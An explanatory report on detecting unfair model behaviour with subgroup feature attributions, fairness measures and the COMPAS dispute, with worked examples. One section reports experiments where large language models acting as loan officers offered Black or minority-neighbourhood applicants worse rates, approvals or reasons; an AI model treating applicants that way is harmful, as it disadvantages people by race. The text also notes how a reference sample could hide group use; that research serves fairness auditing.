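# Using subgroup explanations to detect and reduce unfair model behaviour

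## Groups, feature importance and measures of fairness

A predictive model is a rule, usually learned from past records (its training data), that uses facts about a person (its features) to predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will be arrested again. A model can be right about most people but do badly for a smaller group, because a fact that is informative about the majority may be useless or misleading for that group. One way to detect this problem is to measure how much each feature affects the predictions for one group and compare that with its effect for everybody. One way to correct it is to retrain the model with more weight on some training records than others.

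In a well-known example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, a minority steers its bright students toward mathematics, while the majority steers its own toward finance. A quick way to find bright students is to look for those who study finance. Because the majority is much larger, this rule will usually be right, but it will miss the minority's bright students. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, restate the example in terms of features, saying that studying finance predicts brightness overall but not in the minority, where studying mathematics does. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork added that the rule is also less useful than one that takes into account what studying mathematics means in the minority.

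To use invented numbers, suppose there are 100 students, 80 from the majority and 20 from the minority, and half of each group is bright. If the steering is perfect, the finance rule picks 40 majority students, all bright, and ten minority students, none of them bright. It is wrong about all 20 minority students and right about the other 80.

Membership of the minority is here a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that leaving protected attributes out of a model is an ineffective safeguard, because other features, called proxies, often carry the same information, as a postcode can for race. The finance rule uses neither the protected attribute nor a proxy, since half of each group studies finance and the subject reveals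 nothing about membership, and it fails because it ignores the group. A subgroup is any subset of people, whether defined by one attribute (women), several together (women over 60) or a rule that an algorithm has learned.

### Attributing a prediction to features

A feature attribution is a number for each feature that measures how far the feature moved one prediction, and in which direction. The starting point is the average prediction over some set of people, the reference sample. Many methods compute attributions with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for a problem in game theory: how to divide what a team has earned among members who contributed unequally. Here the features are the team, and the amount to divide is the difference between one person's prediction and the average. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the prediction one would expect for the person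 knowing only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature j is then

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected prediction when feature j is added to the features already known. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, describe the Shapley value more intuitively as the average of this change over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

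Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole amount. Symmetry requires two features to get equal shares if they contribute equally to every set of the others. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never changes the prediction to get zero. Additivity requires each feature's attribution for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its attributions for the separate models.

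Suppose that a better model replaces the finance rule. It uses both subject and group, and gives a score of 1 to every bright student (finance in the majority, mathematics in the minority) and 0 to everyone else. The average score is 0.5. Consider a minority student of mathematics, whose score is 1, so that there is +0.5 to share out:

- If the subject comes first, the expected score falls to 0.2, because only ten of the 50 mathematics students belong to the minority. That is a change of −0.3. Learning the group then lifts the score to 1, a change of +0.8.
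- If the group comes first, the expected score stays at 0.5, because half of each group is bright. Learning the subject then adds +0.5.

Averaging the two orders gives the subject (−0.3 + 0.5)/2 = +0.1 and the group (0.8 + 0)/2 = +0.4. For a majority student of finance, who also scores 1, the same calculation gives +0.4 for the subject and +0.1 for the group.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes too long when there are many features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which approximates them, commonly by filling in the unknown features from the reference sample as though all features were independent of one another. LIME, presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), instead fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of one case, giving the most weight to the copies closest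 to the original. With its default settings, LIME does not produce Shapley values.

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight multiplied by the person's value minus the average value in the reference sample. The attribution therefore depends on which reference sample is chosen. If higher income raises a credit score, an income of $30,000 receives a negative attribution when the reference sample averages $40,000 and a positive one when it averages $25,000.

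### One case, a subgroup, the whole dataset

Attributions explain single cases. Describing a model's behaviour more broadly requires summarising them over many people, and "feature importance" here means that summary. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters across a dataset may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa. A cohort explanation falls between the single case and the whole dataset, and is meant to hold for an entire subgroup.

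Averaging signed values can give a different picture of a feature's importance from averaging absolute values. In the student example, the better model gives the subject an attribution of +0.4 for majority students of finance and −0.4 for majority students of mathematics. The signed average is zero, which would suggest that the subject is irrelevant. The average of the absolute values is 0.4 in the majority, 0.1 in the minority and 0.34 over all 100 students. The overall figure is close to the majority's and does not show how much lower the minority's is. Chang and colleagues call the difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and in the whole dataset a feature importance disparity, and search for the subgroups where it is largest.

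The finance rule, which does the harm, has no such disparity in importance. It raises the prediction for every finance student by 0.5 and lowers it for every mathematics student by 0.5, in both groups. The groups differ in how well each subject predicts brightness, but attributions can only reveal that difference if the model has learned it. So a rule can be wrong about an entire minority without any disparity in importance, and a disparity can also appear in a model that is right about everyone. Chang and colleagues grant that a disparity in importance does not guarantee a disparity in fairness, which has to be established with a separate measure that compares predictions with outcomes.

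### Three measures of fairness

Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that the same share of each group gets a yes. The finance rule satisfies parity because it selects half of the majority and half of the minority. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses an early version of the student example to show that an organisation can satisfy parity and still choose the wrong members of the minority. Hardt and colleagues also object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor if the outcome is more common in one group.

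Their alternative is equalised odds, which requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome for whom the model predicts it, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome for whom the model predicts it. The finance rule violates this requirement as much as possible, because its true positive rate is 100% in the majority and zero in the minority, while its false positive rate is zero in the majority and 100% in the minority. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the people who merit the favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay.

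Calibration by group requires that, among people with the same score, the same proportion have the outcome in every group. Predictive parity, a closely related condition for yes-or-no predictions, requires that the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that prove correct, be equal across groups. Recent work often uses other names for these ideas. For example, *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses "independence" for demographic parity, "separation" for equalised odds, and "sufficiency" for the condition that positive and negative predictions be equally reliable in each group.

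### COMPAS and the conflict between the measures

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool from Northpointe. It scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on the risk that they will commit a new offence within two years. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and its counts give the following rates.

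| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Scored above 4 | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe answered that such a score was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica replied by accepting that the tool might look unbiased to its customers, mainly judges, but said it looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classes as future criminals. Both sides had their figures right, but a judge wants to know how often high scores prove correct, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting one.

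Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two complaints are arithmetically linked. Let p be the prevalence, the share of a group that has the outcome. In a group of n people, np have it, and the model correctly flags np(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of positive predictive value. Dividing the number of false flags by the n(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

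$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same predictive value but different prevalence, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the model predicts perfectly or flags nobody correctly. In the Broward data, this accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. If white defendants had the same predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants but kept their own prevalence, their false positive rate would be 27.5%. That would leave a gap of about 17 points, compared with the actual 21. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while holding the predictive value at 59.1%, would raise their false negative rate to around 70%.

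Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A score that is calibrated within each group can have equal group averages among people who have the outcome, and equal group averages among people who do not, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal outcome rates. Even a score that only roughly meets all these conditions must come from data that roughly fit one of those two cases.

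Demographic parity conflicts with the other two measures for simpler reasons. If a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups, and the groups have the same distribution of scores, their overall outcome rates must also be equal. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different outcome rates, they can have the same share of positive predictions only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which means the prediction carries no information about the outcome. Someone therefore has to choose among the measures on ethical grounds, because the data cannot settle the choice.

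### What the recurring datasets record

Much of the research on subgroup explanations reuses the COMPAS data, which have two known weaknesses. The first is that they record new arrests and charges, not new offences. Chouldechova cites FBI clearance rates of only 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, every comparison between groups will be skewed. The second weakness is a processing error that inflates the two-year reoffending rate. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the corrected rate at 36.2%, against 45.1% in the published dataset. The error also distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

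Researchers use these records in two ways. Mase and colleagues explain Northpointe's predictions without access to the proprietary formula behind them. Chang and colleagues train a new model on the records to predict reoffending, then explain that model. Results from the second approach are evidence about the new model and the county's records, not about Northpointe's tool.

The other recurring dataset is the US census income data, often called Adult, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from features such as age, weekly working hours and marital status. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use it to compare men and women. Chang and colleagues use Folktables, a newer collection of prediction tasks built on US census surveys. When studies treat the income prediction as a stand-in for a loan or job offer, a positive prediction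 is favourable, whereas in COMPAS it can lead to a defendant's detention. A high false positive rate therefore benefits a group in these income studies but harms it in COMPAS.

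## What the importance of a protected attribute shows and misses

A common way to audit a model is to check how important race or sex is to its predictions. Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020) make this an explicit rule in *LimeOut*. They combine LIME explanations of single cases into a list of the features that matter most to the model as a whole. They call the model unfairly biased if the list includes a sensitive feature, such as sex, race or marital status, and unbiased otherwise. If the model is biased, they train new models without the sensitive features on the list and combine the predictions. *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* (2022) follows the same procedure.

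The audit rule suits its inventors' definition of fairness, under which a fair model doesn't use sensitive features, but it is a poor guide to how predictions turn out for different groups. In the student example, the audit would pass the finance rule, which ignores group membership and fails the whole minority. It would flag the better model, which makes no mistakes, because that model gives group membership a mean absolute importance of 0.16.

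*Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019) concludes from experiments with SHAP that importance can identify both group and individual fairness. The experiments used reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts, to weaken the effect of race on a model of the Adult income data. Race then fell in the importance ranking, while age rose from sixth place to fourth. But an intervention that changes both fairness and the importance of race cannot show that one is a reliable sign of the other. Testing that requires cases where one changes without the other.

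### Zero importance without parity

The audit rule works exactly when the model is linear, its features are independent of one another, and one of them is the protected attribute Z. The attribution for Z is then proportional to its weight, so it can be zero for everyone only if the weight is zero. In that case, predictions depend only on features that are independent of Z, so they have the same distribution in every group. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, prove that under these conditions zero importance and demographic parity are equivalent. Both are also equivalent to a criterion they call equal treatment, which requires the attributions to have the same distribution in every group.

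Real features are rarely independent, and Mougan and colleagues give a small example of the problem this can cause. A feature X₁ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and Z is its square, so half of people have Z = 1 and half have Z = 4. The model, β₀ + β₁X₁, does not use Z. If β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 0.2, people with Z = 1 score 0.3 or 0.7, and people with Z = 4 score 0.1 or 0.9. A lender that approved scores of at least 0.8 would accept half of the Z = 4 group and nobody from the Z = 1 group.

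What importance does Z get? The answer could depend on which version of the Shapley value one uses. The interventional version, which SHAP commonly uses, fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, so a feature that the model does not use always gets zero. The observational version fills them in from people who share the known values. It can therefore give credit to an unused feature that carries information about a used one, which makes it the more promising version for detecting proxies. With two features, the observational attribution for Z is

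$$\phi_Z=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{Z\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{X_1,Z\})-v(\{X_1\})\bigr]=\frac{\beta_1}{2}\,E[X_1\mid Z]$$

The first bracket is zero because X₁ is as likely to be positive as negative in either group, so learning Z leaves the expected score at β₀. The second is zero because X₁ alone determines the score. Z therefore gets a Shapley value of zero for every person under both versions, although the predictions depend on it. Shapley values miss this dependence because they measure changes in the expected score, and the two groups have the same average score but different spreads. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the example and its conclusion that the Shapley values of the protected attribute alone cannot establish parity.

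*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) warns that two closely related features can share their importance, so a protected attribute with a proxy can look less important than it is. In an extreme case, everyone in one group lives in one postcode, everyone in the other, equally large group lives in another, and a model gives a score of 1 to the first postcode and 0 to the second. If group is the only feature in an observational calculation, its attribution is 0.5 in size for everyone. Adding postcode halves that to 0.25, because the two features carry identical information. An interventional calculation attributes the full 0.5 to postcode and nothing to group, although the model and its effect on the two groups haven't changed.

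A developer can also deliberately lower the importance of a protected attribute. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) started with a model of the Adult data that predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. They retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex, using a technique from earlier work on manipulating explanations, until its output no longer depended on sex. More than 98% of the test predictions stayed the same, and the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, so an auditor who looked only at the importance of sex would have missed the remaining gap. The attributions for marital status and relationship, which carry much of the same information as sex, went up.

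### High importance in a sound model

The opposite mistake is to treat high importance as proof of unfairness. Age is a protected attribute in many settings and is also among the best predictors of many diseases. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method for cohort explanations with invented patients whose risk of a disease rises with age and with the share of relatives who have had it. A small decision tree predicts who is ill. The researchers measure a feature's importance by how little it would have to change to reverse the prediction, and by that measure age is generally more important than family history. If age were on the list of sensitive features, LimeOut's rule would flag this model, and its remedy would discard a cause of the disease that the researchers built into the data.

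LimeOut lets the user choose the sensitive features, and a user would probably leave age off the list for a medical model. But the user must then decide which uses of age are acceptable before calculating any importance scores, so the scores don't help with that decision.

Meng and colleagues' example also shows that an overall ranking hides differences between subgroups. Age is the most important feature overall, but its importance varies. Both features matter among young patients with a strong family history, while only age matters among young and middle-aged patients with little family history. Neither matters among older patients, since no small change would reverse the prediction.

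*MIMIC-IF* (2021) found something similar with real patients, in models that predict deaths in intensive care from the first 24 hours of a stay. It averaged the importance of each demographic feature within each protected group, then ranked the feature against all the others because explanation methods use different scales. Demographic features ranked higher for some groups than for others, and the patterns were similar across models of different designs. The study doesn't establish how these differences relate to unfairness. Without a comparison of errors, they could reflect either bias or medical differences between the groups.

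### An attribute that changes how income counts

A protected attribute's importance does not show how the attribute affects the model's scores, even when that importance is moderate and undisputed. The attribute may simply raise or lower the scores, or it may change how much the other features count.

Suppose that a bank scores applicants on their group, A or B, and their income x, which is +1 if high and −1 if low. The groups are equally large, and half of each has a high income. The score is 0.5 + 0.3x in group A and 0.4 + 0.1x in group B. With all applicants as the reference sample, the average score is 0.45, and the expected score for someone whose income alone is known is 0.45 + 0.2x. For an applicant in group A:

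- If income comes first, it changes the expected score by 0.2x. Learning the group then adds 0.05 + 0.1x.
- If the group comes first, it adds 0.05. Learning the income then adds 0.3x.

Averaging over the two orders gives an attribution of 0.25x for income and 0.05 + 0.05x for the group. In group B, the same calculation gives 0.15x for income and −0.05 − 0.05x for the group.

The mean absolute importance of income is therefore 0.25 in group A and 0.15 in group B. Over all applicants it is 0.20, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. The attribution for group membership has a magnitude of 0.10 for applicants with high incomes and zero for those with low incomes, so its mean absolute importance is 0.05 in both groups. An auditor who checks only group membership finds that its importance is small, a quarter of income's overall importance, and does not differ between the groups.

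Yet the consequences are large. In group A, high-income applicants score 0.8 and low-income applicants 0.2. In group B, the scores are 0.5 and 0.3. If the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.6, only high-income applicants in group A get loans.

This model combines two differences between the groups. A level shift moves every score in a group up or down by the same amount, as when group B's average score is 0.1 lower. A slope shift changes how much a feature counts, as when income has a weight of 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in the other. The table compares the bank's model with two others that each have only one of these shifts.

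| | Level shift only | Slope shift only | Both (the bank's model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in group A | 0.5 + 0.2x | 0.45 + 0.3x | 0.5 + 0.3x |
| Score in group B | 0.4 + 0.2x | 0.45 + 0.1x | 0.4 + 0.1x |
| Importance of group | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Importance of income, overall | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Importance of income, A and B | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| Average score, A and B | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
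| High-income applicants who get loans | A and B | A only | A only |

The overall importance of both features is the same in all three models, even though one of them lends to high-income applicants in both groups and the others only to those in group A. This is not a quirk of rounding. In this set-up, if L is the difference between the groups' average scores and S the difference between their income weights, the mean absolute importance of group is

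$$\max\left(\frac{|L|}{2},\ \frac{|S|}{4}\right)$$

so the smaller term has no effect on it. With a level shift of 0.1, income could count equally in both groups or three times as much in one as in the other, and the importance of group would still be 0.05.

Computing the importance of income separately for each group reveals the slope shift but understates its size. Income's weight is three times as large in group A, but its importance is only five-thirds as large, because the Shapley value assigns half of the interaction between income and group to the group attribute. Even an exact measure of the shift would not show whether it is unfair, since that depends partly on how well income predicts repayment in each group.

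### Level and slope in loan decisions by language models

Both shifts occur in experiments where large language models act as loan officers. Researchers can give a model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and observe the effect without computing attributions.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2024, revised 2025), Cook and Kazinnik tested five open models available in July 2024. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants to resemble real ones, then asked each model what interest rate to offer each applicant if Black and if white. When the prompt included income, loan amount, credit score and two standard measures of debt, all five models offered Black applicants higher rates on average, by between 5 and 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Four of the five gaps exceeded the 6.5 basis points that the paper cites for human lenders after similar adjustments.

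For one of the models, Mistral v0.3, they also estimated how the rate varied with each feature while averaging over the others. The curves for Black and white applicants had similar shapes but different heights (a level shift). Comparing the importance of credit score between the two groups would reveal little, because the score changes the rate in much the same way for both. The gap would appear in the importance of race itself.

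However, averaged curves can make a level shift look more uniform than it is. Mistral's average gap of 14 basis points came from only 46 of the 197 applicants, whose net gap averaged about 60 basis points. The other 151 received the same offer whatever their race. The shape of the gap also depended on the prompt. When Mistral saw only race and a credit score, the gap in interest rates was widest at scores below 600 and shrank above 650, so the credit score counted differently for the two groups. The direction of the gap also differed between models. With this shorter prompt, one of the five, Command R, charged white applicants 97 basis points more.

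Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, designed their experiment to measure both shifts. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790. They then fitted GPT-4 Turbo's 6,000 recommendations with a regression of the form

$$y=\beta_C\,\text{Credit}+\beta_B\,\text{Black}+\beta_{BC}\,\text{Black}\times\text{Credit}+\phi$$

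where y is the recommendation, credit scores are in standard deviations from the mean, and φ is a separate constant for each original application. The coefficient β_B captures the level shift at an average credit score, and β_BC captures the slope shift. For approvals, the estimates were −0.085 and +0.048. A Black applicant with an average score was thus 8.5 percentage points less likely to get approval than an identical white applicant, and one whose score was a standard deviation lower was 13.3 points less likely.

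Across both races, an extra standard deviation of credit score raised the approval rate by 4.3 points. Every application appeared equally often with each race and score, so we can calculate the separate slopes, which are about 1.9 points for white applicants and 6.7 for Black applicants. Credit score counted more for the disadvantaged group, whereas income counted less for that group in the bank example. The steeper slope does not mean Black applicants were treated better, because a poor score lowered their approval rate more.

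A ceiling effect could also produce this pattern. If a model approves nearly all white applicants, a better credit score cannot raise their approval rate much, so even a uniform penalty on some underlying scale would appear as a difference in slopes. However, Bowen and colleagues found the same pattern with a logistic regression, which allows for that ceiling, and in interest rates, where the penalty for Black applicants grew from 35 basis points at an average score to 47 at the lower one. The difference in slopes is therefore probably real, though it was found in a model from early 2024.

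A later experiment found neither shift. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Equal averages can conceal a slope shift, as the table shows, so they also compared the races within each band of credit scores and found no significant difference. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the white name and ten the Black one.

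But a model can make identical decisions for two groups and still treat their features differently. If the bank lent to everyone who scored at least 0.5, the model with only a slope shift would approve all high-income applicants and reject all others in both groups, even though income counted three times as much in group A. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, report a case that may be of this kind. They gave 8,373 real mortgage applications to four small open models, once with details of the actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with details of a mostly white neighbourhood nearby. They never stated the applicant's race, so an audit could not have measured its importance. Llama 3.1 still rejected 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood.

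Mistral rejected applications at nearly the same rate whether the neighbourhood was Hispanic or white, but it gave different reasons. Among the New York applications that it rejected in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.56 with the white one. It cited the uninformative reason "Other" in 51.3% of the Hispanic versions and 7.7% of the white versions. The reasons a language model states may not be the features that affected its decision, so they are weaker evidence of a slope shift than attributions would be. The applications also lacked credit scores, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete file.

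## How an explanation of a subgroup is computed

To find out how much a feature counts in a subgroup, an auditor has to choose who belongs to the subgroup and which reference sample to measure attributions against. The second choice is easy to miss. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, call it important but often overlooked, because it changes the question that the attributions answer. (Despite its name, the cohort Shapley method of Mase and colleagues is not a cohort explanation, since it explains single cases.)

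### Choosing the reference sample

In the bank example, the score is 0.5 + 0.3x in group A and 0.4 + 0.1x in group B, where x is +1 for a high income and −1 for a low one. A high-income applicant in group B scores 0.5. The auditor could compare this applicant with all applicants, with group B or with group A, and each comparison gives a different explanation of the same score.

| Reference sample | Average score | Attribution for income | Attribution for group |
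|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Group B only | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Group A only | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

The last row starts from group A's average of 0.5. If income comes first, the expected score rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.5 once the group is known. If the group comes first, the score falls to 0.4, then rises to 0.5 once income is known. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives +0.2 for income and −0.2 for the group. When group B is its own reference sample, group membership gets zero because everyone in the sample shares it.

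All three rows are correct. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the reference sample should match the contrast the user wants to explain. The last row answers the question "Why does this applicant score no better than the average person in group A?" by showing that group membership has cancelled out the benefit of a high income. The second row answers "What distinguishes this applicant from others in group B?" A lender that wanted to hide its use of group membership could choose the second row and truthfully report that group membership had an importance of zero.

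Using each group as its own reference sample also has the advantage that the attributions for income, 0.3x in group A and 0.1x in group B, match the weights in the model exactly. With all applicants as the reference sample, they were 0.25x and 0.15x, which understated the slope shift. The drawback is that the level shift no longer appears in the attributions, only in the starting points, 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B. An auditor can therefore tell the two shifts apart by reporting both the importance of income and the average score in each group, because a slope shift makes the importances differ (0.3 against 0.1) and a level shift makes the averages differ.

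This works because the groups have the same incomes. Suppose instead that the bank scores everyone 0.5 + 0.3x, but only a quarter of group B has a high income. Group B's average score is then 0.35. If each group is its own reference sample, the mean absolute importance of income is 0.3 in group A and 0.225 in group B, even though the model treats income the same way in both. The signed average is zero in both groups, so the attributions don't show that group B scores worse because of its lower incomes. An auditor who wants to explain that gap needs a reference sample that includes people from outside the group.

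Chen and colleagues show how the reference sample affects explanations of a model that uses US health survey data to predict death within 15 years. They explained the model's prediction for a 74-year-old man by comparing him first with the general population and then with older men. Age and sex dominated the first explanation. In the second, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity contributed much more, because being active is more unusual among older men. They recommend forming reference samples by clustering people on traits such as age and sex, partly because patients cannot change these traits to reduce their risk. That makes sense for medical advice, but in a fairness audit it would remove the attributes the audit is meant to examine.

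*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses an even narrower reference sample. It compares each person with the average feature values of people in a given group who have the same true outcome, and uses these averages to train models whose explanations are similar across groups. Training holds the averages fixed while it adjusts the model, since it could otherwise reduce the measured disparity by moving the reference points without reducing the unequal treatment.

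### How averages leak information from outside the subgroup

The simplest way to explain a subgroup is to compute attributions for everyone against the whole dataset, then average them over the subgroup's members. But the result depends partly on how the model treats other people. For the interventional Shapley value, Chen and colleagues show why. The attribution for a person x is an average of comparisons with each member b of the reference sample D:

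$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}\phi(x,b)$$

In the table above, each attribution in the first row is the average of the two below it. The same holds for applicants in group A. Their income attribution is 0.3x when they are compared with their own group and 0.2x, halfway between the two groups' income weights, when they are compared with group B. The average is 0.25x.

If w is the weight of income in group B, the importance of income in group A is 0.225 + w/4. If the bank raised w from 0.1 to 0.3, the importance of income in group A would rise from 0.25 to 0.30, although nobody in group A would get a different score. Meng and colleagues call this leakage. LIME has a similar problem because the altered copies it creates of a case can fall outside the subgroup.

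For Shapley values, recomputing the attributions with only the subgroup as the reference sample prevents this kind of leakage. This has to be done before averaging, because no average of the original attributions can separate the two groups' weights.

### Groups chosen in advance and groups found from the model

An auditor can define subgroups by demographic attributes before looking at the model. These groups match the categories that discrimination law protects, stay the same across models, and let the auditor compare error rates directly. But the auditor has to guess which groups matter, and one explanation may not fit everyone in a group. MCML (2026), a German machine-learning research centre, illustrates the second problem with a model of bicycle rentals. On average, demand rises around noon, but commuters ride mostly at 8am and 6pm, while weekend riders prefer lunchtime, so the average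 describes neither group well. An average over all women could similarly hide opposite effects among younger and older women.

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, argues that subsets picked by users may not be the ones that a model treats differently. VINE instead finds subgroups from the model's behaviour. For each person, it varies one feature, holds the others fixed, and records how the prediction changes. The result is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. VINE then takes three steps for each feature:

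1. It clusters people whose curves have similar slopes.
2. It describes each cluster with a single rule, such as "age over 40", that best separates the members from everyone else.
3. It merges clusters whose rules use the same feature and direction and nearly the same threshold.

The clusters are formed before the rules, so a rule may describe its cluster poorly, and the rules for different clusters can overlap. The user also has to choose the initial number of clusters. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) avoids these problems by using a decision tree to form the groups. It shifts each ICE curve so that its average is zero, then tries every possible split on the other features. It keeps the split that makes the curves within each part most alike, and repeats the process in each part. Every person ends up in exactly one clearly defined group.

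Applied to income in the bank example, REPID would immediately split applicants by group. The shifted curves run from −0.3 to +0.3 in group A and from −0.1 to +0.1 in group B, so this split removes all the variation. If the model had only a level shift, every curve would run from −0.2 to +0.2, and REPID would have no reason to split. So neither REPID nor VINE, which clusters by slope, would detect a penalty of the same size for everyone in group B. These methods can discover an unexpected slope shift, but an auditor still has to compare average scores to detect a level shift.

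The REPID paper's main real-data example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Sex accounted for the most variation in the effect of age (28%), followed by passenger class (17%). For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell sharply between infancy and early adulthood. For women in the upper and middle classes, it was high at every age. REPID found the difference between the sexes without anyone specifying that comparison in advance. The result is a good example of a protected attribute changing how another feature affects predictions, but it describes a historical disaster, not an unfair decision by the model. Herbinger and colleagues say only that such differences might reveal bias where a feature's influence should not vary.

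REPID produces a separate set of groups for each feature it explains. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, which finds one set of groups for several features together and works with Shapley values as well as ICE curves. The user specifies which features to explain and which ones the tree may use for splitting. An auditor could therefore allow splits only on protected attributes and measure how much of the variation in the other features' effects those attributes account for.

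In its COMPAS example, the GADGET paper allows splits on every feature. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on data from 3,373 Black and white defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated them a high risk for violent reoffending. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. These splits removed 86% of the variation in the features' effects. The tree never split on race or sex, but differences in predicted risk by race and sex seemed largest among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. An audit of race alone would have averaged over these groups. However, the study did not compare the predictions with later offences, and its explanations describe the model trained to imitate COMPAS rather than COMPAS itself.

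A tree can also split on the wrong feature when two features are closely related, which is a particular concern with proxies. In a simulation where the right feature had a correlation of 0.9 with another, GADGET's first split used the other feature in 30% of runs when it explained a neural network with ICE curves. This happened in 3% of runs with Shapley values and in none with accumulated local effects, which avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values.

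Leakage affects the search for groups as well as their explanations. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which one feature's effect had five different slopes, depending on the values of four others. With a boosted-tree model, GADGET went beyond its first split in only 10% of runs when it used Shapley values computed once on the whole dataset, but in 87% when it recalculated them after every split. Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the features involved, so when many features interact, each gets only a small share. Recalculating within a group where one of those features is effectively constant makes the remaining differences easier to detect.

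### CohEx

Meng and colleagues build this recalculation into CohEx, which converts methods such as SHAP and LIME into cohort explanations. They set out several criteria for a good result:

- **Generalisability:** the cohort's explanation should be close to the attributions of its members. The measure is the average squared distance between them.
- **Conciseness:** there should be few cohorts.
- **Locality:** changing the model only outside a cohort should not change the cohort's explanation. The test randomises some of the model's outputs outside the cohort and measures how far the explanation moves.
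- **Stability:** repeated runs should produce similar cohorts, and adding one random case to a cohort should barely change its explanation.

They also require cohorts to occupy separate regions, so that two people with very different features do not end up in the same cohort just because their attributions match.

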